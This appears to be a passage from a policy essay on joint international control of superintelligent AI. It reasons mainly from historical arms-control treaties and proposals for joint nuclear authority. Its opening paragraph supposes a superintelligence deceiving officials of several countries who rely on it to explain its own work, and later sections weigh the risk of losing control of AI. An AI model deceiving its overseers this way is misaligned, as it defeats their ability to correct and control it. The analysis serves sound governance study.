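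Separate checks may also fail against the AI itself. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, points out that theories of government have always assumed the governors and the governed have comparable minds. Rost proposes six conditions for judging an authority when that is no longer true, including accountability, non-domination and corrigibility (people's continued ability to correct it). Officials from nine countries might all miss the same deception by a superintelligence, particularly if they relied on it to explain its own work, which would make nine checks little better than one.

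Divided power does not avoid this problem. If three national projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance of at least one failure would be 14%. A single project would have fewer chances to fail, but nobody would have a rival AI to help contain the damage.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney gives the best general reply to the fear of domination in his 2007 book *Bounding Power*. He argues that people face danger both from anarchy, where nobody restrains rival powers, and from hierarchy, where nobody restrains the ruler. Nuclear weapons worsen both dangers, because rival states can destroy one another within hours and a single leader may be able to order the attack. A world government with its own nuclear arsenal would therefore replace the first danger with the second.

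Deudney's alternative is "negarchy", in which the parties restrain one another through shared institutions and none of them rules. His main historical example is the United States between its founding and the Civil War. The states kept their own militias, and in 1860 the federal army had about 16,000 soldiers for a country of 31 million people. The arrangement kept the peace among the states for more than seventy years. It collapsed when Southern states left to protect slavery, after an election convinced them they were losing influence over the federal government.

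For AI, this reasoning favours an authority that mainly prevents dangerous work. Anyone who took control of a body that only licensed and inspected projects would gain much less than by taking control of one that built superintelligence, as MAGIC and Forethought's project would. But a licensing and inspection body would also offer its members less, so they might see little reason to stay. Mutual restraint works only if members can resist one another, so even Deudney's solution needs some balance of power inside the institution.

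### Vetoes and violations

Suppose five states run an authority and vote in proportion to what they have invested. State A has 40% of the votes, B has 25%, C has 15%, and D and E have 10% each. Inspectors catch A training a forbidden model, and the other four want to cut off its access to the shared data centres. A good voting rule would let them do so, but would not let A and B cut off D on a false charge.

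| Voting rule | B, C, D and E act against A, which is guilty | A and B act against D, which is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Every member has a veto | Fails, because A objects | Fails, because D objects |
| Majority of weighted votes | Passes with 60% | Passes with 65% |
| Two-thirds of weighted votes | Fails with 60% | Fails with 65% |
| Two-thirds of weighted votes, without the accused | Passes with 100% | Passes with 72% |
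| Two-thirds of weighted votes and of members, without the accused | Passes with 100% and four of four members | Fails with 72% but only two of four members |

Only the last rule gives the right result in both cases, but it still lets B protect a guilty ally. With A excluded, C, D and E have just 58% of the remaining votes. Powerful states may also refuse to join a body that takes away their vote when they most need it. The UN Charter reflects this difficulty. A permanent member of the Security Council must abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but it can veto sanctions or military action against itself.

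In February 2022, a day after invading Ukraine, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution condemning the invasion. The United States and its allies acted outside the Council, imposing sanctions and freezing about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, but the war continued.

Forethought's draft treaty has a similar weakness. It classes enforcement and amendments as major decisions, so the United States could block action against itself and changes to the rule. The draft also postpones the permanent arrangements until as late as five years after AGI, when the leading member might be able to dictate them. Allies could use the proposed kill switches without a vote, so the switches may matter more than the voting rules.

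A deadlock does less harm if dangerous work needs approval before it can begin, because members who cannot agree on the next training run have to wait. An authority could also make enforcement the default, by automatically cutting off a violator's chips until members voted to restore them. The World Trade Organization adopted a similar rule in 1995, making rulings on trade disputes binding unless every member voted to reject them. But a powerful member may still find another way to block enforcement. The United States later blocked the appointment of new WTO appeal judges, and since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few members to hear cases.

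### Schelling's nervous world

Even a well-designed vote may come too late if a member has already left with the technology. Thomas Schelling considered this problem for nuclear weapons in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962). States that gave up their bombs would still know how to build them, so they might race to rearm in a crisis, and the threat to rearm could become a deterrent. He returned to the question in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009).

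Schelling cared about how many bombs a government could produce and how soon, whether or not it had any in stock. He compared this to Switzerland, which does not really have an army but could raise one in a day. The United States took about five years to build its first two nuclear weapons. Schelling guessed that India, which had already built some, might need only a few weeks to build them again. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his refrigerator's freezer, so every responsible government would have to assume that others had hidden some.

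If war seemed likely, each government would rush to rearm because it expected the others to. The first to finish might bomb its rivals' nuclear facilities or demand their surrender. Schelling concluded that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis" and that the urge to strike first would dominate.

He also saw ways to calm the race. Former nuclear powers could make clear that they would answer any rearmament with their own. They might even agree to rebuild small arsenals together, under the same inspections that had checked their disarmament. Michael O'Hanlon, in work published by Brookings (2012), argues that any treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should include clear rules for when major powers could rearm after a violation. A Hudson Institute paper discusses the ability to rebuild weapons as a possible deterrent to at least some kinds of breakout.

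### What a member could take with it

AI would make the early stage of a breakout much faster. A state that copied the shared project's model weights could use the model the same day, though it would still need a large number of chips to train a successor. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

Suppose the project has a million chips, and training its next model would take all of them three months. If they are all at one site, the host can seize them and finish in three months, while the other members have none. If five members host 200,000 each, a member that leaves with its share needs 15 months, while the remaining four need less than four. If one member hosts half, as the United States would under Forethought's plan, and leaves with its share, each side needs six months.

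A model that could do AI research would shorten these times. Barnett explains that such a model could find better methods by running, without another large training run. If those methods cut the required computation to a fifth, the departing member with 200,000 chips would finish in three months instead of 15. The others could keep their advantage only if they still had the model and could make the same discoveries.

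Fear of losing control of AI could make leaving a shared authority less attractive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the common assumption that a pause on superintelligence goes against each state's self-interest, and points to signs that governments have growing reason to worry about losing control. Suppose leaving is worth 100 units if the AI stays under control and −400 if it does not, while staying is worth 30. With a 10% chance of losing control, leaving is worth 50 on average, so the state leaves. With a 20% chance, leaving is worth nothing on average, so the state stays. But a government that trusts its own engineers may think its own risk is near zero, even if it considers everyone else's projects dangerous.

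### Who should hold the weights and chips

| Arrangement | What a departing member takes | Effect on the gain from leaving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in several countries | The chips on its territory, and perhaps the models running on them | Smaller if the other members keep more chips | A member with half the chips can match all the others |
| Split custody of the weights | One piece, which is useless alone | Small, unless it has secretly copied the whole model | The others may be unable to unlock their own model |
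| Equal copies for all members | A complete model | No advantage in the model itself, because everyone has it | Any member can use the model alone, and thieves have more targets |

Split custody works well against a member that has only its own piece, but the full weights are exposed whenever the model runs. Barnett notes that ordinary training also leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and that a developer could extract them much more easily than an outsider could. A member that secretly kept a full copy could then stop the others from unlocking the model. If unlocking took six of nine pieces, that member could withdraw its own piece and sabotage three more, leaving the others with only five.

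Schelling had a similar worry about proposals to store nuclear warheads away from their missiles. An attacker could then disable the weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the means of bringing them together.

Giving every member an equal copy removes this danger, since a member that leaves takes nothing the others lack. Its advantage then depends mainly on how many chips it has. But if each of nine members had a 5% chance of having its copy stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 37%. Every member would also be ready to leave immediately, much like the rearming states in Schelling's nervous world.

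Combining these approaches could work better. Members could split the weights in normal times and agree that if one of them broke away, each of the others would receive a full copy. This would be the AI equivalent of O'Hanlon's rules for rearmament, and it would reduce the gain from leaving without giving everyone a copy from the start. Members would need to keep backup pieces in secure places so that sabotage could not lock them out of the model. They would also need reliable evidence of a violation, because a false alarm would release the full copies too.

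### Enforcing the rules against a nuclear power

Alex Bollfrass answered Schelling in *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009). He expected a world without nuclear weapons to have stronger enforcement than the Security Council provides today, so states would have less reason to rearm. This reply is less useful for AI, because the authority might have to confront a state that still had nuclear weapons.

The other members could first cut off trade and new chips. That would hurt a state that relied on imports, but a member that had already seized 500,000 chips might finish its next model before the shortage mattered. They could also try the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, with the same risk of starting a war.

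Barnett accepts that enforcement might require military force in extreme cases and that leaders may be unwilling to promise it. He thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also be worried enough to act against a violator. That may be true if the violator is a small state, but to act against the United States, Russia or China, leaders would have to fear the AI more than nuclear war.

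In practice, nobody could be sure of stopping a nuclear-armed member from leaving. The other members would have to ensure that it gained nothing by leaving, mainly by being able to keep up with its military AI.

### Whether joint control adds anything to a balance

If members stay because the others could match any member that left, joint control itself depends on a balance of power. The institution can still be useful because it can reduce the lead a state has when a race starts. Without it, a state might begin a crisis with a secret six-month lead. A member that broke away would start with the same model as the others and fewer chips than they have combined, and they would have a better chance of noticing its preparations.

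Schelling thought the nuclear powers had reached a quiet relationship after decades of learning to protect their forces from surprise attack, and he did not want them to trade it for a race to rearm. States competing over AI have no such relationship to lose, so a tense joint project could still be safer than an open race, even if it was more dangerous than the nuclear deterrence Schelling wanted to keep.

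The objection does defeat pooling when one member is stronger than all the others combined, because only its own restraint then makes it keep its promise to share. The United States and China could avoid this if neither held a majority of the chips. Suppose each hosted 400,000 of the project's million chips and neutral countries hosted the other 200,000. If either power broke away, it would need seven and a half months to train the next model, while the remaining members would need five. Those figures would be reversed if the neutral countries sided with the power that left, so both powers would have to trust the neutral countries to oppose whichever one broke the agreement.

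## Balances and arms limits since 1815: how long they held and why they ended

If joint control of AI ultimately depends on a balance of power between its members, the history of earlier balances matters to pooled authority as well as to balancing. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more common than wars between states. The few that bound rival great powers are the closest comparisons for AI, because each member was strong enough to leave.

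### The Concert of Europe

After defeating Napoleon, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia redrew the map of Europe and agreed in November 1815 to meet regularly to keep the peace. They admitted France in 1818. Under this arrangement, known as the Concert of Europe, no great power was supposed to change the settlement alone, but each could keep as large an army as it liked. In 1816 Tsar Alexander I proposed that they all reduce their forces together. The British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, replied that the powers differed so much in resources, frontiers and ability to rearm that it would be very hard to agree on a fair scale for their forces.

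Britain dominated the seas and Russia had the largest army, but neither could control Europe against the other four powers. Violations were easy to detect because ambassadors would notice an army crossing a border. When Belgium revolted against Dutch rule in 1830, diplomats from the five powers met in London and agreed to make it independent and neutral. France might otherwise have annexed part of Belgium, and Britain might have fought to stop this. French troops entered Belgium twice to drive back the Dutch and withdrew both times.

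No two great powers fought each other for 38 years after the settlement of 1815. The peace broke down over the Ottoman Empire, which was weakening and which the settlement did not cover. In July 1853 Russia occupied Moldavia and Wallachia, two states under Ottoman authority, to press its claim to protect the empire's Orthodox Christians. The other four powers drafted a compromise, which Russia accepted. The Ottomans demanded changes, and then a leaked document showed that Russia read the text as confirming its claim. Britain and France abandoned the compromise, and by March 1854 they were at war with Russia.

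Historians disagree about how much the Concert had achieved. Paul Schroeder thinks the powers had learned to seek security through shared rules. Korina Kagan argues that in the Ottoman crises the powers followed their own interests and ignored the rules when it suited them. Exhaustion after two decades of war and fear of revolution also kept them cautious. By 1853 both had faded. Metternich, the Austrian minister who had guided the Concert for decades, had lost office in the revolutions of 1848. France had a new emperor, Napoleon III, who wanted to undo the settlement the powers had made against his uncle.

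### Warships on the Great Lakes

Britain and the United States raced to build warships on the Great Lakes during the War of 1812. In 1814 Britain launched a ship with more than 100 guns on Lake Ontario, though river rapids kept it from ever reaching the sea. The two governments ended the race in 1817 with the Rush–Bagot agreement, which allowed each side one armed vessel on Lake Ontario, one on Lake Champlain and two on the upper lakes. No vessel could exceed 100 tons or carry more than one 18-pound gun, and either side could leave on six months' notice.

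The Rush–Bagot Agreement of 1817, which limits British and American warships on the Great Lakes, is still in force. It has never had inspectors, because people on shore could see what was in the harbours. Both sides broke its limits at times. Britain did so after the Canadian rebellions of 1837–38, and in 1843 the United States launched the USS Michigan, which was several times the permitted size. In November 1864, after Confederate raids from Canada, the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave. It cancelled the notice in March 1865, before it took effect.

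The Rush–Bagot agreement survived an enormous shift in power towards the United States, but this put little strain on it. The Americans could threaten Canada by land, and Britain could threaten American ports from the ocean, so neither gained much by cheating on the lakes. Britain also kept building canals and forts to defend Canada, so the agreement moved some of the arming to land. The two countries settled their main remaining disputes in 1871 and then had little reason to rearm. A limit on frontier AI would probably be harder to keep, because governments expect frontier AI to matter far more than gunboats on the lakes did.

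### The Washington naval system

States also agreed to limit capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), the main weapon of the age. In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, some of them half built. The treaty that followed in February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It stopped nearly all construction of new capital ships for ten years. The three largest navies also agreed not to fortify new bases in much of the western Pacific. *The Purposes of Arms Control* explains the limits on ships and bases as a joint effort to give defenders the advantage there.

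Japanese naval planners believed they needed 70% of American tonnage to defeat a fleet that had crossed the Pacific, but the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave them 60%. The gap was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew that Japan would settle for 60%. Katō Tomosaburō, the admiral who led the delegation, thought the ratio was good for Japan, because the United States could build far more ships if nothing limited it. He was probably right, but he died in 1923, and many younger officers regarded the ratio as an insult.

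The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped the race in capital ships for over a decade without inspectors, since naval attachés and spies could watch a battleship during the years it took to build. But the treaty limited only the size of cruisers, to 10,000 tons each, and not their number, and the navies soon began building them up to that size. Japan designed the aircraft carrier Ryūjō to weigh less than 10,000 tons because carriers that small did not count towards its carrier limit. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on cruisers. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not. A cap on large AI training runs could similarly shift competition towards running more copies of models trained just under the cap.

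The 1930 treaty caused a political crisis in Japan. That November an ultranationalist mortally wounded the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the treaty through. Officers who opposed the limits gained control of the navy. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Within a year Japan had begun building the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice the old maximum size. Japan had also cheated while still a member, but it ended the system by leaving openly, as the treaty allowed.

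Katō's fear then came true. In 1940 Congress voted to expand the US Navy by about 70%.

### How parity made nuclear limits possible

In 1962 the United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. A freeze would have made that lead permanent, and an equal ceiling would have required the United States to give it up. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, so neither side would have to give up much under a limit near existing levels. President Lyndon Johnson had already argued for such a limit in a secret 1967 letter to the Soviet premier, quoted in Perkovich's *No Losers*. Johnson warned that a race between missile defences and the missiles meant to defeat them would bring "colossal costs" without making either country much safer.

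In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The ABM Treaty allowed each country two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors each. The SALT agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 launchers for land-based missiles and the United States 1,054, but the Americans had more bombers and were ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. Each country could accept being behind in one area because their forces were about equal overall.

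SALT limited launchers but did not count warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union added warheads to their missiles on a large scale in the 1970s. A country with 1,000 launchers could triple its warheads without breaking a limit on launchers by replacing single-warhead missiles with missiles that carried three. Perkovich adds that American presidents usually had to win support for treaties by funding weapons that the treaties did not limit. Senator Stuart Symington complained about this in 1972, while the talks were still under way.

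A second SALT treaty, in 1979, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the US Senate never approved the treaty, but both countries largely kept to it for several years.

### Abolishing missiles and cutting warheads

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further and abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors checked compliance until 2001, after which each side relied on its own intelligence.

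Vaynman argues that political upheaval helped make the treaty possible. American officials had assumed that Soviet leaders would cheat, but under Mikhail Gorbachev they were no longer sure. Suppose a state gains 10 units from a deal if its rival complies and loses 20 if the rival cheats. Inspections use up 1 unit but catch cheating early enough to reduce the loss to 5.

| Chance that the rival cheats | Expected value without inspections | Expected value with inspections |
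|---|---|---|
| 90% | −17 | −4.5 |
| 50% | −5 | 1.5 |

A state signs an arms agreement only if it can carry out inspections and is not certain that its rival is hostile. A change of government can change how hostile the rival seems, so it can make an agreement possible or end one.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, survived the dissolution of the Soviet Union five months later. Russia took on the Soviet obligations, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory. The American and Russian stockpiles have fallen from peaks of about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads to roughly 4,000 each, excluding retired ones. Treaties were only part of the reason, because the end of the Cold War also removed much of the need for so many weapons.

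### What cheating did to the treaties

Egel and Vaynman point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021) that arms control often continued despite cheating. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that the ABM Treaty prohibited. It also broke the second SALT agreement by developing a new missile and encrypting test data. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty anyway, and dealt with the old violations only in 1989. Since 1972 their treaties had set up joint commissions where officials could raise such complaints privately.

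President Ronald Reagan cited Soviet cheating in 1986 when he announced that the United States would no longer keep to the SALT limits. Egel and Vaynman therefore understate the effect of the violations on SALT when they write that the violations did not end either agreement.

The ABM Treaty survived a Soviet violation, the Krasnoyarsk radar, by more than a decade. Russia was complying when the United States withdrew in 2002. American officials wanted defences against missiles that Iran or North Korea might one day launch, a threat the treaty's negotiators had not had in mind. The INF Treaty did collapse over cheating, with the United States leaving in 2019 after Russia deployed a banned missile. But Perkovich suggests that Russia may have cheated because the balance of forces had turned against it since 1987. Meanwhile China, which had never joined, had built many missiles of the kind that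 the treaty barred the United States and Russia from having.

### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the last limit guarded against breakout because it covered spare launchers that could quickly return to service. Both countries met the limits by 2018.

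Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped exchanging data. American intelligence found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the cap on deployed warheads for part of 2024. The caps held fairly well for years without inspectors, but each side became less certain about the other's forces.

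Moscow's own complaint was that the United States had wrongly stopped counting 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers after converting them to non-nuclear use, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026), an explainer from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In 2025 Congress provided $62 million for reopening converted submarine tubes once the treaty had expired. The funding suggests Russia had reason to doubt that the conversions were permanent, though it does not prove that the United States had broken the treaty.

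New START allowed only one extension, which the two presidents used in 2021. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that American officials wanted a new deal covering Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. Russia has demanded that future talks include Britain and France.

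Exceeding the limits would take long enough to give a rival some time to respond. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that each country could nearly double its deployed warheads by fully loading every missile and bomber. Crews could arm bombers within days or weeks, but loading American submarines would take many months because they would have to return to port in turn.

### Why a third power makes limits harder

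During the Cold War, China stayed outside the treaties, but its forces were too small to upset them, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China now has more than 600 warheads and that the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, including retired ones. An equal limit of 600 would require the United States and Russia to give up at least 88% of their warheads, while a limit of 5,000 would let China increase its arsenal about eightfold.

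Even three equal arsenals might not satisfy everyone. Perkovich explains that the United States wants enough forces to deter Russia and China together. If Russia had 1,550 deployed warheads and China reached 1,000, the United States would need 2,550 to match them both, which would leave Russia 1,000 behind.

If Russia also wanted to match the other two combined, it and the United States could both succeed only if China had no warheads. Let the American, Russian and Chinese totals be *a*, *b* and *c*. The United States needs *a* ≥ *b* + *c*, and Russia needs *b* ≥ *a* + *c*. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2*c*, so *c* must be zero. Governments could avoid this problem by settling for forces that can survive an attack, which don't need to match anyone's. That would require the United States to give up the goal of matching Russia and China combined, which it did not have when China's arsenal was small.

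The United States, Russia and China also link arms control to other disputes. Washington and Moscow used to keep nuclear talks fairly separate, though they could not always do so, as the Afghan war showed. Russia now wants a broad improvement in relations before arms control talks. China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan. AI talks between Washington and Beijing could easily stop for the same reasons.

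### What remained in late 2026

By December 2026 no treaty capped the nuclear forces of the United States, Russia or China. Older agreements still banned nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Washington–Moscow hotline still existed. New START's ban on interfering with the other side's monitoring satellites had expired with the treaty. The Union of Concerned Scientists had warned that it would in *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*.

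Russia's foreign minister said in February that his country would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. Russia could withdraw that promise at any time, and no inspections backed it. The day New START expired, American and Russian commanders agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Talks on a new treaty did not follow. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

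The Shenzhen declaration of 19 November promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It gave no timetable and did not mention negotiations on cuts, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks. The omission may mean very little, since China had repeated in February that it would not negotiate.

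### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

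The Biological Weapons Convention could not reassure states that their rivals were complying, even when they were. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme too. The United States could not easily have proved him wrong, because vaccine and weapons laboratories use much of the same equipment. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, partly because it thought inspectors would miss cheaters and expose commercial and defence secrets.

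The biological weapons ban still had some value. It gave governments that did not want these weapons a common rule to write into their own criminal law, and it made exposure embarrassing enough that the Soviet Union lied about Sverdlovsk. It may also have discouraged some countries from starting programmes, though most had little interest in them. A ban on dangerous AI without verification might similarly influence law-abiding companies and governments, but it would be poor protection against a determined rival.

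### Did treaties only record restraint that states already wanted?

Egel and Vaynman describe a common view that states sign only treaties they would comply with anyway. If so, long-lived treaties may show only that their members did not want to arm.

In several cases, states agreed to arms limits that matched what they were already inclined to do. The United States gave up biological weapons years before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. The 2002 Moscow Treaty set limits on deployed warheads that the American and Russian presidents had already planned to meet. In 1921, Congress was reluctant to pay for the large fleet that Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to give up.

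The INF Treaty does not fit the common view well. According to Perkovich, the official Richard Perle persuaded Reagan in 1981 to propose abolishing intermediate-range missiles, partly because an administration that seemed willing to negotiate could more easily get money for new weapons. The United States began deploying its own missiles in Europe in 1983. Gorbachev then unexpectedly accepted the proposal, and the Americans had to destroy missiles that were only a few years old. The Soviet biological programme also contradicts the common view, since Moscow signed a ban it did not intend to obey.

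The explanation also leaves out the difference between a state that wants to stop arming and one that wants to stop only if its rival does too. Johnson's letter and Russia's promise of February 2026 both described the second kind of state. For such states, a treaty can make a real difference by letting each side know what the other will do. The Federation of American Scientists notes that both countries planned their new nuclear forces on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's limits.

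What states do after limits end can help a little to separate the explanations. Japan began building giant battleships soon after the Washington system lapsed, but this is weak evidence because Japan had left in order to build more. Better evidence is that Britain and the United States both started new battleships in 1937, which suggests that Japanese restraint had been one reason for their own.

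| Arrangement | How states checked it | War between members | Effect on arming | Shifts in power | Changes of government | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert of Europe, 1815–1853 | Diplomats | None for 38 years | No limits | Failed as the Ottoman Empire declined | Survived several, but not Napoleon III | A crisis in a region the settlement left out |
| Rush–Bagot, since 1817 | Open view of harbours | None | Few warships on the lakes, but more forts | Survived | Survived | Still in force |
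| Washington system, 1922–1936 | Attachés and spies | None while it lasted | Fewer capital ships, more cruisers | Failed | Failed in Japan | Japan rejected its share |
| SALT, 1972–1986 | Satellites and other intelligence | None | Fewer launchers than without it, but many more warheads | Survived Soviet growth | Survived until Reagan's second term | Soviet cheating and American objections |
| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | Satellites and other intelligence | None | Very few missile defences | Failed as new missile powers emerged | Survived the Soviet collapse, but not George W. Bush | The US wanted wider defences |
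| INF Treaty, 1987–2019 | Inspectors until 2001, then intelligence | None | Abolished one class of missile | Failed as Russia and China rearmed | Survived the Soviet collapse, but not Putin and Trump | Russian cheating and American withdrawal |
| START and New START, 1991–2026 | Inspectors and satellites | None | Large cuts | Survived Russia's decline, but not China's rise | Survived until 2026 | No agreement on a successor |
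| Biological Weapons Convention, since 1975 | No inspections | None that it clearly prevented | Little effect on the Soviet Union | Survived | Survived | Still in force |

Nuclear deterrence probably did more to prevent war than the nuclear treaties did, so that column is weak evidence for the treaties. Two patterns are better supported, even if many members already wanted some restraint. Limits worked best on large, visible weapons that took years to build, and competition then moved to whatever they did not cover. The agreements between great powers tended to end when a member no longer accepted its share or wanted protection from a country outside the deal, and inspectors could do little about either.

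## Attempts at shared military or nuclear authority since 1945

Arms limits left every state in command of its own weapons, so a state that disliked its share could leave the agreement and start building again. Since 1945 governments have sometimes tried to put weapons, or the industries behind them, under joint control. The boldest attempt came in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place the dangerous parts of the technology under international control.

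### Why inspection alone would fail

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. After seven weeks, the consultants concluded unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons would give no security if it relied on inspection alone. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, sets out their findings.

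The consultants first tried to design an inspection system. They found that making reactor fuel and making bomb material involved many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to work out what the owner of a legal plant meant to do with its product. A single plant that enriched uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments.

Talented scientists would not want to work for an agency that only policed others. Such an agency would also fall behind, because its staff could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Governments would go on competing for uranium, and one that suspected its rival of cheating would have a reason to cheat too. In their theory of arms control, Coe and Vaynman stress the military weaknesses that inspectors might discover. Barnard and colleagues worried more about industrial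 secrets, and about the resentment that foreigners with special privileges would cause.

### What the international authority would own

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into bomb material, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do most other work under licence, such as running small research reactors. They could also run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which contained additives that made it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from the authority's own plants.

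Joint ownership would make inspection much simpler. If only the authority could legally mine uranium, any national mine an inspector found would be a "red light", whatever the ore was for. The authority would also gather information through its ordinary work of surveying for ore, running plants and advising laboratories. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might request access through an international court.

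The plan depended on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Geologists expected to find rich deposits only under special conditions. The consultants did not expect anyone to reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future. The United States exploded a fusion device only six years later, but the device needed a fission bomb to set it off, so control of uranium would still have covered fusion weapons.

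The authority would have no army strong enough to defend its plants from their host countries, so its charter would spread plants and stockpiles among countries. A government that seized those on its own soil would reveal its intentions, and the other countries would still have similar plants on theirs. If five countries each hosted two equal plants and one seized its two, the other four could take over the remaining eight and together have four times its capacity to make bombs.

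The United States could keep its bombs at first. The authority would take control of raw materials, then production plants, and finally explosives, while American scientists released information in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might cut up to a year from a five-year bomb programme in a country with the necessary industry and ore. If the plan collapsed partway through, the United States would still be ahead in atomic weapons. This reassured Americans but gave Soviet leaders a reason to distrust the schedule.

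### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch's speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the authority and its monopoly on dangerous work but added penalties. The treaty would punish offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. Individuals could face trial on the principles that the Allies were applying to Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator.

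Baruch's reason was speed. "To delay may be to die," he told the delegates. He thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but one that seized an international plant might do it in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

The consultants had relied much less on a vote. They wanted enough warning for other states to act "alone or in concert", and the UN Charter already let states defend themselves against attack without the Security Council's permission. Removing the veto would have added little. A great power ready to seize an atomic plant would not have returned it after losing a vote, and forcing it to do so would probably have meant war. The demand to remove the veto did give the Soviet Union a good reason to object, since the veto was its main protection in an organisation where most members sided with the United States.

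Baruch also specified that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls and punishments were in operation.

### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed that order five days later. He proposed a treaty that banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy their stocks within three months of its taking effect. Only the United States had atomic weapons then, about nine of them. Governments would keep control of their own atomic industries and punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would remain.

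The Soviet position later shifted slightly. The historian David Holloway describes the change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, drawing on cables between Joseph Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet delegation appeared to oppose all verification. Molotov then asked Stalin to let him propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council's system, and Stalin agreed in November. In June 1947 Moscow proposed regular inspections of declared plants but still rejected international ownership.

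| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
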